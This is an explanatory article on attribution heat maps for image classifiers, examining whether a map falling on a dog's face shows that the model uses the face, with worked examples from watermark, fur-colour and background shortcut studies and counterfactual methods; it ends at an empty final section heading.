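# Does a heat map on the face show that an image classifier uses the face? Attribution maps and the dog-versus-cat shortcut problem

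## What is a heat map of a classifier's decision, and what would it have to prove?

An attribution map, or heat map, is a picture that scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to one decision of a model. The model is usually an image classifier, a program that takes a photo and gives a score to each possible label, such as "dog" or "cat". The importance scores are laid over the photo as colors, often with red for high values, so the result looks like a thermal image. Attribution maps are also called saliency maps, sensitivity maps or pixel attribution maps. Researchers have published dozens of methods for making them since 2013.

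Developers use these maps to check what a classifier has learned. If the red falls on the animal's face, they often conclude that the classifier recognises the animal by its face and not by something accidental, such as the lawn behind it. Whether a map can support that conclusion depends on what its numbers measure, which varies a good deal between methods.

### From pixels to a label

A digital colour photo is a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers. Most classifiers in the research on attribution maps are convolutional networks, which process this grid in layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one. Its first layer slides 96 small filters across a photo 224 pixels wide and records how strongly each spot matches each filter. Each filter produces a grid of responses called a feature map. The layer sets negative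 responses to zero (an operation called ReLU), keeps the largest response in each small neighbourhood, and passes the result to the next layer's filters. Early layers respond to corners and patches of colour. Some features in the fourth layer respond to dog faces, and some in the fifth respond to whole dogs in various poses.

The final layers combine all of this into one raw score per label, the logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities:

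$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each label and outputs the label with the highest logit. With only two labels, the probability of "dog" depends only on the difference between the dog logit and the cat logit. The classifier can therefore label a photo "dog" because it contains much that raises the dog logit or little that raises the cat logit.

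Training sets the filters automatically, adjusting them over many labelled photos (1.3 million in Zeiler and Fergus's case) until the correct labels get high probabilities. The only guidance is the label, which doesn't indicate which part of the photo should matter.

A cue is any property of an image that a model can use to choose a label, such as a shape, colour, texture or background. The shape of the face is an intended cue for telling dogs from cats, since the designers want the model to use it. But if most of the dogs in the training photos stand on grass and most of the cats lie on sofas, grass also predicts "dog". Statisticians call such an accidental link a spurious correlation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier that could use either the body of the car or the highway behind it, and notes that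 ordinary training does nothing to prevent it from using the highway. Test photos from the same source also show highways behind the cars, so a high test score does not expose the problem.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. "Shortcut" can also mean the unintended cue that such a rule relies on. The cue need not be part of the natural scene. For example, researchers have deliberately trained cat-and-dog models to depend on a watermark.

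A model relies on a cue if changing only that cue in the image changes the model's output. This is a causal claim. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that most attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, instead measure associations relative to a chosen reference. These associations can be interpreted as causal effects only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

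### How the maps are made

In the formulas below, $x$ is the photo, $x_i$ is the value of one pixel, and $f(x)$ is the model's score for the label in question.

Occlusion is the most direct method. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the photo and ran the classifier again at each position:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with patch } p \text{ covered})$$

The number for a patch is how much the score falls when the square covers it, and it is negative if the score rises. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) notes that one map takes hundreds of runs. The choice of a grey square over a blur or a circle is arbitrary.

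The gradient method avoids the repeated runs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a model that simply multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. There, the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one photo a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score. A single backward pass through the network yields all of them:

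$$M_i = \max_{\text{colour}} \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,\text{colour}}} \right|$$

Each pixel's number is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel changed by a tiny amount, in whichever colour channel has the strongest effect. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", which is more than a derivative can show. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a counterexample, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 rather than 0 entirely because of the input.

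Integrated Gradients is their remedy. The method starts from a neutral baseline image $x'$, usually all black, fades it step by step into the real photo, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Each pixel's number is its share of the difference between the photo's score and the baseline's score, and the shares add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$. The shares also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a perfectly black pixel gets zero because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, so a black nose can be missing from the map even if the classifier uses it.

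Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in the paper *Grad-CAM*, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. It gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight, the average gradient of the score over all $Z$ positions of that map, and then adds up the weighted maps:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

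The number at each position measures how active the features are there, after weighting each feature by its average effect on the score. The ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map had 14 by 14 cells, so on a photo 224 pixels wide each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. In their best-known figure, a photo of a dog and a cat, the map for "boxer" highlights the dog and the map for "tiger cat" highlights the cat.

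Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the score as a quantity to hand back through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give the output unit a relevance equal to $f(x)$. Each unit $k$ then divides its relevance $R_k$ among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, that is, its activation $a_i$ times the connection weight $w_{ik}$:

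$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

A unit's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. A pixel's value is its share of the score, positive if the pixel is evidence for the label and negative if it is evidence against it. Conservation alone does not determine the map. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that conserves the total but gives every pixel the same sign as the prediction, which is seldom realistic. They define LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy with different results.

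LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the inside of the model. It cuts the photo into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and makes many copies in which a random selection of patches is grey. Then it fits a simple linear model $g$ to the classifier's answers:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

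Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of patches still visible in it, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ keeps the number of patches in the explanation small. The number for a patch is how much its presence adds to the predicted probability in this local approximation of the classifier.

These quantities differ enough that the maps often disagree. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* applies three methods to a photo of a dog sitting behind a book. The network labelled the photo "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The gradient map and its smoothed version highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted only the book area. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

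### What the display removes

The displayed heat map shows less than the method computed. Gradient maps usually show absolute values. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) explains why this helps with natural photos. A dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, but the sign makes no difference to whether the object is a ball. With Integrated Gradients or LRP, however, the sign separates evidence for a label from evidence against it, so a display of absolute values gives a face the same colour whether it counts for or against "dog". Grad-CAM removes the evidence against the label, and the LIME paper shows only the patches with positive weights.

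The maps also lose fine detail. Raw gradients look like speckle, so Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the photo, compute a map, repeat this about 50 times and average the results. They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps. They also cap the most extreme values at the 99th percentile, because otherwise a few pixels take up the whole colour scale and the rest of the map turns almost black. For Grad-CAM maps, software stretches the coarse grid to the size of the photo, which makes smooth blobs with no more information than the original cells.

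Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct answer to compare their maps with. Following earlier work, they judged the maps by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. This is a reasonable way to get legible pictures, but it becomes a problem when somebody later uses such a picture to show that a model ignores the background, because a method selected for highlighting objects will tend to highlight them.

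### The Pomeranian

Zeiler and Fergus made their occlusion maps to find out whether a classifier identifies the object in a photo or just uses the surrounding context. One test photo showed a Pomeranian and a tennis ball. The most probable label remained "Pomeranian" for most positions of the grey square. When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the label changed to "tennis ball".

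Bau describes how surprising such results were at the time, because it had been far from clear that a dog classifier would depend on any small part of an image. Here the sensitive area was narrow and lay where a person would look, so it seemed almost obvious that the network recognizes dogs by their faces.

Zeiler and Fergus also took five frontal photos of dogs, hid the same part of the face in each, and measured how consistently the network's internal features changed from photo to photo. A lower score means a more consistent change. In the fifth layer, hiding an eye scored 0.067 or 0.069 and hiding the nose 0.079, compared with 0.107 for random patches. So the network treated eyes and noses as corresponding parts at that layer. By the seventh layer, the difference had almost disappeared, with the three facial parts scoring 0.068 to 0.069 and random patches 0.073. The measurement also doesn't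 show what the label depends on. In another of their photos, the strongest fifth-layer feature responded to faces, while the output was sensitive to the dog.

The Pomeranian result is stronger evidence than most heat maps because it comes from an intervention. But the square removed everything in the area at once, including eyes, outline, fur and colour, and replaced it with a flat grey block of a kind that was probably absent from the training images. Because Zeiler and Fergus recorded probabilities, part of the drop may also reflect a higher logit for "tennis ball" rather than a lower one for "Pomeranian".

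### From "on the face" to "uses the face"

The sentence "the map is on the face, so the model uses the face" compresses four steps:

1. The map reflects this model, so that a model with different weights would have produced a different map.
2. The coloured region affects the output.
3. The intended property of that region, such as the shape of the face, is what counts, and not some other property in the same place.
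4. The same holds for other images, and no cue outside the region does the work.

Some published papers still infer what a classifier uses from a heat map alone. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) reports a map for a small network that tells handwritten 4s from 9s. The map highlights the loop and stem of a correctly classified 9, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the network bases its decisions on the correct parts of the image. Other papers use tests to support some of the steps between the map and such a conclusion.

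A heat map that merely traces the outlines in a photo can look convincing, so a map's appearance doesn't show that it reflects the model. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) describes a common check, in which researchers replaced the weights in the last part of their network with random values. The maps had been sharply localised on the hand but became nearly uniform, so they depended on what the network had learned. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), some other methods have proved insensitive to the model's parameters.

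To see whether the region affects the output, researchers delete pixels in the order of their map scores and track the fall in the predicted probability. The area under that curve is small if the probability falls quickly. For the sign-language network it was 0.081, against 0.211 when the pixels were deleted in random order. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), a study of tree recognition from bark, states that its maps "fall on bark, not background", but reports a much narrower gap, 0.298 (±0.154) against 0.342 for a random order. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with occlusion, the effect of covering parts of the image, on 2,510 photos. They found a rank correlation of 0.254, which is weak, though higher than for the older methods they tried. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that deletion may lower a score only because the damaged photo looks like nothing in the training data.

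Even a perfect result on both counts gives only a location. A face region contains a shape, a fur texture, a set of colours and perhaps a collar, and the map highlights them all in the same red. *CE-FAM* (2025), a paper on concept-based explanations, notes that saliency maps in general highlight regions and leave the interpretation to the user. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM showed that it used the face and hairstyle. The face was a shortcut here because 78% of the doctors in the training photos were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the model had learned to go by gender. The map led the researchers to this fault only because they already knew that a face should not determine whether someone is classified as a doctor or a nurse. If the classifier had been for dogs, the same highlighted region would have seemed to show that it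 was working properly.

The last step is the hardest to prove with a map. Ribeiro and colleagues, who built a husky-and-wolf classifier that depended on snow, state in the same paper that an explanation can be faithful to a model near one photo without being faithful to the model as a whole. Some cues also have no location. The paper mentions a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro", which no selection of patches can explain because the tone is everywhere. A diffuse cue can be hard to see even when a method gives it full credit. If half the score comes from a face and half from a background with fifty times as many pixels, each background pixel gets on average a fiftieth as much colour as each face pixel.

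Backup cues cause another problem, and two small functions are enough to show it. Suppose that $x_1$ is 1 if the dog's face is visible and 0 if it is not, and that $x_2$ does the same for a watermark. One model gives the full score if either cue is present, $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. The other needs both, $f = x_1 x_2$, a function that Sarpong and Commey use to illustrate how attributions depend on the baseline. For a photo with both cues, the methods assign these numbers to the face and the watermark:

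| Method | Either cue is enough | Both cues are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion of one cue at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline with neither cue | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions for both models, although hiding the face leaves one model's score unchanged and reduces the other's to zero. Occlusion distinguishes the models, but when either cue is enough, it assigns zero to both cues, so it doesn't show that the model would label a photo "dog" from the watermark alone. Finding that out requires testing the model on a photo with the watermark and no dog's face.

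## What is the dog-versus-cat shortcut problem?

The dog-versus-cat shortcut problem arises when two classifiers score about the same on ordinary test photos, but one has learned to tell the animals apart and the other has learned an accidental pattern in the data. The test score doesn't distinguish them, so a developer needs other evidence, and a heat map is an obvious candidate. Many experiments use the 25,000 labelled cat and dog photos that the website Kaggle released for a competition in 2013. Researchers can plant a shortcut in them, so they know which cue a model is likely to have learned and can check whether a heat map reveals it.

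### A watermark in the corner

Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (Astrid Bertrand, Adam Pearce and Nithum Thain, December 2022) interactively demonstrates the problem. It first shows the predictions of two classifiers, Model A and Model B, for the same 50 test photos. The predictions differ little, and it is hard to say which model would be better to deploy. On another set of photos, Model A still recognises the cats, while Model B labels almost every photo "dog".

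The cause is a watermark in the corner of every cat photo, both among the 50 test photos and in Model B's training data. Model B, which Google PAIR calls the Watermark Model, can therefore label the test photos correctly with the rule "watermark means cat, no watermark means dog", without having learned what either animal looks like. Model A, the Normal Model, was trained on photos without watermarks, so it could not learn this shortcut.

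The unmarked photos made the fault easy to find, but developers often have no such photos because they don't know which accidental feature to exclude. Google PAIR therefore uses attribution maps to try to find the watermark.

Occlusion can reveal a cue that decides the label, but it can miss the cue if the boxes are too small. When a large black box covers the bottom left corner of a marked cat photo, the Watermark Model changes its label from "cat" to "dog". With smaller boxes, the corner no longer stands out on the map. Each box then hides only part of the watermark, and the rest is apparently enough for the model.

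Google PAIR squares each gradient in its gradient maps, which reduces the speckle and discards the sign. The Normal Model's maps highlight features such as eyes, noses and body shape, but they are hard to interpret. The Watermark Model's maps generally highlight the corner, even in photos with no watermark, though those maps are noisier. Highlighting an empty corner makes sense because a watermark there would change the model's score considerably.

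### Counting the bright pixels

Google PAIR also measures how much of a map falls on the watermark. Let $W$ be the smallest rectangle that contains the watermark, and let $T$ be the 0.5% of values in the map with the highest squared gradients. The measure is the share of $T$ that lies inside $W$:

$$\text{share} = \frac{|T \cap W|}{|T|}$$

The cut-off is so low because most gradient values are close to zero. On a photo 224 pixels wide and 224 high, it would keep about 250 pixels. A map unrelated to the watermark would still have some of those pixels in the rectangle by chance, in proportion to the rectangle's area, so a share slightly above zero means little. Somebody also has to draw the rectangle first, so the measure can only test a cue that somebody already suspects.

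The demonstration compares three models, trained with watermarks on 0%, 50% and 100% of the cat photos respectively. It tests each model on photos of cats and dogs, with and without the watermark.

The 0% model, the Normal Model, labels all the cats and nearly all the dogs correctly, with or without a watermark. The 100% model, the Watermark Model, labels many marked dogs "cat" and many unmarked cats "dog". Most of its strongest gradients lie inside the rectangle, so a developer who saw these maps would have a good idea of what had gone wrong. This pattern is weaker for photos without a watermark, and a few maps of misclassified cats don't highlight the corner at all.

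The 50% model is harder to diagnose. When it labels a marked dog "cat", most of the strongest gradients are still on the watermark. It also labels many unmarked cats "dog", but very few of the maps for those photos highlight the corner.

Cats without a watermark are at risk of being classified as dogs. Suppose the training set has 100 dog photos and 100 cat photos, and 50 of the cat photos have a watermark. Every photo with a watermark then shows a cat. Of the 150 photos without one, 100 show dogs, so a photo without a watermark is twice as likely to show a dog as a cat. If the animal is hard to recognise, that can be enough to make the classifier choose "dog".

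### Why the maps missed the missing watermark

A map of an unmarked cat would have to show that the watermark is missing, and the usual methods are poorly suited to this. Occlusion can only remove things from the image, so covering a corner that has no watermark barely changes the score. Integrated Gradients and LRP distribute the score over the photo's pixels, and the pixels in that corner show only carpet or lawn.

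The gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes to the photo. A filter that detects the watermark finds no match in an empty corner, so the ReLU sets its response to zero. If a tiny change to one pixel leaves the response at zero, no gradient passes through this filter, even though a complete watermark would activate it strongly. The Watermark Model's maps often highlight the empty corner anyway, presumably because some of the model's filters remain active there.

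Google PAIR mentions another possible explanation in a footnote. The 50% model can use both the animal and the watermark, and it may need only one of them for a given photo. Perhaps it misclassifies some unmarked cats because it learned to recognise cats poorly, and the map correctly leaves the corner dark. The Watermark Model's misclassified cats are better evidence against the maps, since that model labels nearly every photo without a watermark "dog".

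### A model that used colour

At the end of the demonstration, readers see maps from three "mystery models" for the same four photos and guess which models rely on a spurious correlation. Mystery Model 2 decides by the colour of the animal. Its maps seem to highlight the animal's face and body, which most people would consider the right place. Google PAIR warns that in this case the maps "might even do more harm than good", because they can persuade people that the model makes correct decisions for good reasons.

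The maps may well have been accurate, since the fur that shows the colour is on the face and body. The Normal Model's maps also highlight the animal.

### Bright dogs and dark cats

The colour shortcut appeared before this demonstration in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), which used it to study errors that a model makes with high confidence. In the paper's example, all the dogs in the training photos are black and the cats are white or brown. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so a model can learn to use only colour and then confidently label a white dog "cat". The researchers selected Kaggle photos in a similar way and built an algorithm that chooses which confident "cat" predictions a person should check. It often chose white chihuahuas and brown dogs, but chose white cats much less often because the training data had included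 white cats.

Kim, Kim and colleagues made the datasets that later researchers adopted in *Learning Not to Learn* (2018). They sorted the Kaggle photos by hand into bright and dark animals and left out ambiguous ones, such as Dalmatians. TB1 has 10,047 photos of bright dogs and dark cats, and TB2 has 6,738 photos of dark dogs and bright cats. A model trained on TB1 that used only colour would score 0% on TB2, because the colours are swapped. One that used only the animal's shape should do about as well on TB2 as on photos with the same colours as TB1.

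Two later experiments repeated the test. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, sorted the photos by asking a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images, whether each animal had dark fur. Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, used the dataset of Kim and colleagues to compare methods for removing such biases. The table gives the accuracy of models with ordinary training, in percent:

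| Experiment and training photos | Same colours as in training | Swapped colours | All colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, bright dogs and dark cats | not reported | 75.0 | 92.5 |
| Kim and colleagues, dark dogs and bright cats | not reported | 66.5 | 85.2 |
| Penzel and Denzler, light dogs and dark cats | 93.9 | 45.8 | 69.4 |
| Penzel and Denzler, dark dogs and light cats | 92.8 | 48.5 | 70.9 |
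| Seo and colleagues, colour fully tied to species | 97.3 | 20.0 | not reported |

A model that Penzel and Denzler trained on photos of all colours scored between 89% and 93% on each of their three test sets, so the swapped photos are not simply harder. Their other models evidently learned something from the colours, but none of the models in the table used colour alone, since even the worst labelled a fifth of the swapped photos correctly.

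Kim and colleagues' models held up best, probably because they had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos, before they were trained on the biased data. *Network Randomization* (2019), a later study with the same photos, left out this pretraining to avoid the advantage it gives. Seo and colleagues also started from random weights. Other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap.

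Turning the photos grey helped only partly, since a white dog is still brighter than a black cat in a grey photo. In tests by Kim and colleagues, scores on swapped photos rose from 75.0% to 83.7% for the model trained on bright dogs and from 66.5% to 71.9% for the one trained on dark dogs.

If every dog in the training data is bright and every cat is dark, the labels fit "dog" and "bright animal" equally well. *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (2022) calls the task "almost unsolvable" when a model has only such labels to learn from, so its dataset includes 685 exceptions (white cats and black dogs) alongside 3,425 black cats and white dogs. *CosFairNet* (2024) uses 80 or 452 exceptions alongside 8,037 photos that follow the rule. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) varies the share of dark dogs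 from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

Seo and colleagues kept the original photos, with their perfect correlation, and created edited photos that break it. Their program lists keywords for each photo, finds the keyword most closely tied to each label, and uses an image editor to change either that property or the animal. For the cats and dogs, it identified fur brightness. Training on the original and edited photos together raised accuracy on swapped colours from 20.0% to 59.0%, while accuracy on familiar colours stayed at about 97%.

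The heat maps of such colour-trained models look much like those of Mystery Model 2. Penzel and Denzler applied several methods, including occlusion, LIME and gradient-based maps, to a photo of a light-furred dog. In many cases the head was the most important region, but they found it hard to tell from the maps whether its shape, the ears, the fur colour or something else was responsible. They then darkened the fur step by step in an image editor. Both models trained on biased colours changed their label as the fur darkened, while the model trained on all colours kept the label "dog". Darkening the background did not change any of the labels.

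### Where a shortcut can be

A person can spot the watermark on a heat map because it lies away from the animal, but can't easily spot the use of fur colour, which lies exactly where the intended cues are. It therefore helps to sort shortcuts by where they appear in the photo.

Some shortcuts lie outside the animal, such as watermarks and logos. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) mentions a watermark on horse photos in a well-known image collection, and marks on chest X-rays that identify the hospital or the device. Scenery is a more natural example. In the cat and dog photos from *MetaShift* (2022), most of the cats are indoors and most of the dogs are outdoors. *HSFM* (2026) uses a version with 611 training photos of cats on sofas or beds and 512 of dogs on benches or bikes, and tests the model on animals with shelves behind them. The shelves remove the familiar scenery without suggesting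 the wrong animal, so a model that used only the background would do no better than guessing, whereas a model that relies on colour is systematically wrong when the colours are swapped.

Maps are most likely to reveal these shortcuts, since anyone can see when a map highlights a sofa. But the photo has to contain the cue, and the map must be fine enough to separate it from the animal. A Grad-CAM cell 16 pixels wide can include both the edge of a cat and the cushion under it. The watermark results also suggest that a shortcut becomes harder to see when it is less regular in the training data. This matters for later experiments such as *Feature salience* (2026), which put a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.

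Fur colour is the main example of a shortcut on the face, although it also extends over the body. A fine-grained map might separate a collar from the animal, but no increase in resolution will separate a cheek's colour from its shape.

A shortcut can be spread over the whole image. Suppose all the cat photos came from one camera and all the dog photos from another with a slightly different lens. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) imitates this by laying a faint noise pattern over the entire image, with a different pattern for each label. For comparison, it also uses a local shortcut, a line of three red or blue pixels in the upper left corner. An occlusion map could reveal the line. But covering one patch of the noise pattern leaves the rest intact, so the score may hardly fall. A gradient map might show the noise pattern as a thin scatter of bright pixels, which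 is hard to distinguish from the speckle that such maps have anyway.

Medical images contain similar cues. *Localized Shortcut Removal* lists scanner type and image size among those a model can use. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) tentatively reports that the shortcut signal in a set of chest X-rays appeared to be spread over many regions. Diffuse colour on a map can at most raise suspicion of a shortcut. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), standard explanation software still has difficulty detecting shortcuts, especially the more complex ones, without further analysis.

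In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a unit in a network as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit can have a negative connection to a detector for the concept and a positive connection to something else, which keeps the unit active when the concept is missing. A "dog" output could encode the absence of a watermark this way, with a negative connection to a watermark detector.

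Hesse and colleagues tested the idea on photos of skin lesions. In their training data, every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. On new photos without patches, the model labelled 99% of the malignant lesions correctly but only 4% of the benign ones, so it called nearly everything malignant. Next, they trained a model with a penalty for any importance the map for "benign" gave to the patch. This model did much better on photos without patches, but when the researchers added patches to the malignant lesions, it recognised only 17% of them. It had largely stopped using the patch as evidence for "benign" but still used the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant".

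Hesse and colleagues found the trace in a map that people don't normally compute, the map for the label "malignant" on a benign photo with a patch. The patch appeared there as negative evidence. When they extended the penalty to this map, accuracy on malignant lesions with patches rose to 43%. For cats and dogs, the equivalent is the map for "dog" on a cat photo with a watermark. If the absence of a watermark counts as evidence for "dog", the watermark should appear in this map as negative evidence, as long as the display distinguishes negative values from positive ones. The developer still needs a photo that contains the watermark.

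A classifier can also rely on the absence of a facial feature. Hesse and colleagues looked for reliance on absent features in ordinary networks trained on ImageNet by inserting small image patches into photos that strongly activated a given unit. In one network, patches chosen to suppress the unit lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 0.94, while random patches lowered it only to 2.68. Features of similar breeds often suppressed units that respond to one dog breed. For instance, the label "Irish setter" can depend partly on the absence of another breed's snout. No heat map of the setter's photo can highlight that snout, because it isn't in the photo.

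## If the map falls on the face, which property of the face is the model using?

A map can colour a patch of cheek the same way whether the model uses the patch's brightness, its fur texture or part of an outline. This is how maps for cat-and-dog models could fall on the head even though the models relied on fur colour. A very small example shows that the problem would remain even if the map were perfectly accurate.

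### Two models with the same map

Suppose a photo has only three pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ are on a dog's face and $x_3$ is in the background. Two models calculate the logit for "dog" as follows:

$$f_A = 2(x_1 + x_2), \qquad f_B = 2(x_1 - x_2)$$

Model A responds to the overall brightness of the face, so it is a simplified fur-colour model. Model B responds to the contrast between the two pixels, such as pale fur next to a dark eye, which is about the simplest kind of shape.

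The gradient is $(2, 2, 0)$ for Model A and $(2, -2, 0)$ for Model B. In absolute values the two maps are identical, with two bright pixels on the face and a dark background. But the models react differently when the photo changes:

| Change to the photo | Change in A's logit | Change in B's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Both face pixels brighter by 0.2 | +0.8 | 0 |
| $x_1$ brighter by 0.2, $x_2$ darker by 0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |
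| Any change to the background | 0 | 0 |

Other methods have the same difficulty. If $x_1$ is 0.9 and $x_2$ is 0.2, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the face pixels scores of 1.8 and 0.4 for Model A, and 1.8 and −0.4 for Model B. Covering one pixel at a time with black gives the same scores.

A signed map would distinguish the models, because its value at the second pixel is negative only for Model B. Both models are linear, so the signed gradient lists all their weights and describes them completely. For a deep network, the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to one photo, and a person would have to recognise a meaningful pattern in tens of thousands of positive and negative values.

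Most displays don't keep the sign of each value. One that shows only positive values, as with Grad-CAM or LIME, would show $x_1$ for Model B and leave out $x_2$, although the model needs both to measure contrast. Averaging the signed values over a larger cell would be worse, because a cell containing both face pixels would get $(2 - 2)/2 = 0$, and Model B would appear to ignore the face.

### A husky and a flute

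*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) presents two maps of the same photo of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. Rudin accepts that such maps can help determine which parts of a photo a classifier leaves out, but they don't show what it does with the remaining parts.

The three-pixel photo suggests one way this can happen. If brightening the face raises the husky logit and lowers the flute logit by the same amount, the gradients are $(2, 2, 0)$ and $(-2, -2, 0)$, and their absolute values are identical. The face would then be evidence for a husky and against a flute, which is sensible. A less reassuring cause, which Rudin mentions, is that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and a photo has the same edges whatever the label. We can't tell from the figure which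 explanation is right, or from a single photo how common the problem is. In the well-known Grad-CAM figure, the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" did differ, but those labels referred to two animals in different places.

Rudin also criticises papers that show a map only for the correct label. A reader who sees only the husky map will probably think the model recognised the husky by its features. Also seeing the flute map makes that conclusion much less tempting, and a gradient method needs only one more backward pass to produce it.

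### Two kinds of nose

Maps for nearly opposite labels can also highlight the same part of the face. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) studied existing classifiers that score photos of faces for 40 attributes, including "pointy nose" and "big nose". The classifiers differ only in the weights of their last layer. The researchers mapped both nose labels with gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method. In their example, all the maps centred on the nose, so the maps could not show what kind of nose each classifier responds to.

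Counterfactual images could. These are realistic edited versions of a photo that change a classifier's output. Cohen and colleagues made them with an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that turns a photo into a list of numbers $z$ and a decoder $D$ that turns such a list back into a photo. To edit a face, they changed $z$ in the direction that lowers the score of a chosen classifier $f_b$:

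$$z_\lambda = z - \lambda\,\frac{\partial f_b(D(z))}{\partial z}$$

They increased $\lambda$ in steps until the score had fallen by 0.6 or began to rise again. Then they gave the reconstructed original and the edited face to a second classifier $f_1$ and compared the two changes:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{f_1(D(z_\lambda)) - f_1(D(z))}{f_b(D(z_\lambda)) - f_b(D(z))}$$

A value of 1 means that both scores fell by the same amount, 0 means that the second score did not change, and −1 means that the second score rose by as much as the first fell. When the edits lowered the "pointy nose" score, the average relative change for "big nose" was −0.86. When they lowered the "big nose" score, the average for "pointy nose" was −0.42. The two classifiers therefore respond to noses in opposite ways.

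When the edits lowered the "big nose" score, they also lowered the scores from classifiers for other parts of the face, "bushy eyebrows" by 0.82 times as much and "smiling" by 0.61 times as much. A smile widens the nose, so the drop in the "smiling" score may be reasonable, but it is harder to see why editing the nose should change the eyebrow score.

To test the method, Cohen and colleagues built a faulty "smiling" classifier by adding 0.3 times the "arched eyebrows" score to the ordinary "smiling" score. For the face they show, the relative change for "arched eyebrows" rose from 0.01 to 0.97. They also tried an older method that makes counterfactuals by changing the pixels directly. It lowered the "smiling" score by adding many small swirls to the face, which didn't reveal the eyebrow fault.

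The results depend on the autoencoder, because a property it can't change will never appear in the edits. They also depend on the second classifier. If a cow classifier and a chicken classifier both lower their scores when they detect a beach, the method will find them aligned, even though neither is responding to the animal. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues refer to classifiers by their labels and don't assume that the "big nose" classifier measures nose size.

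### Ears, pupils and mouths

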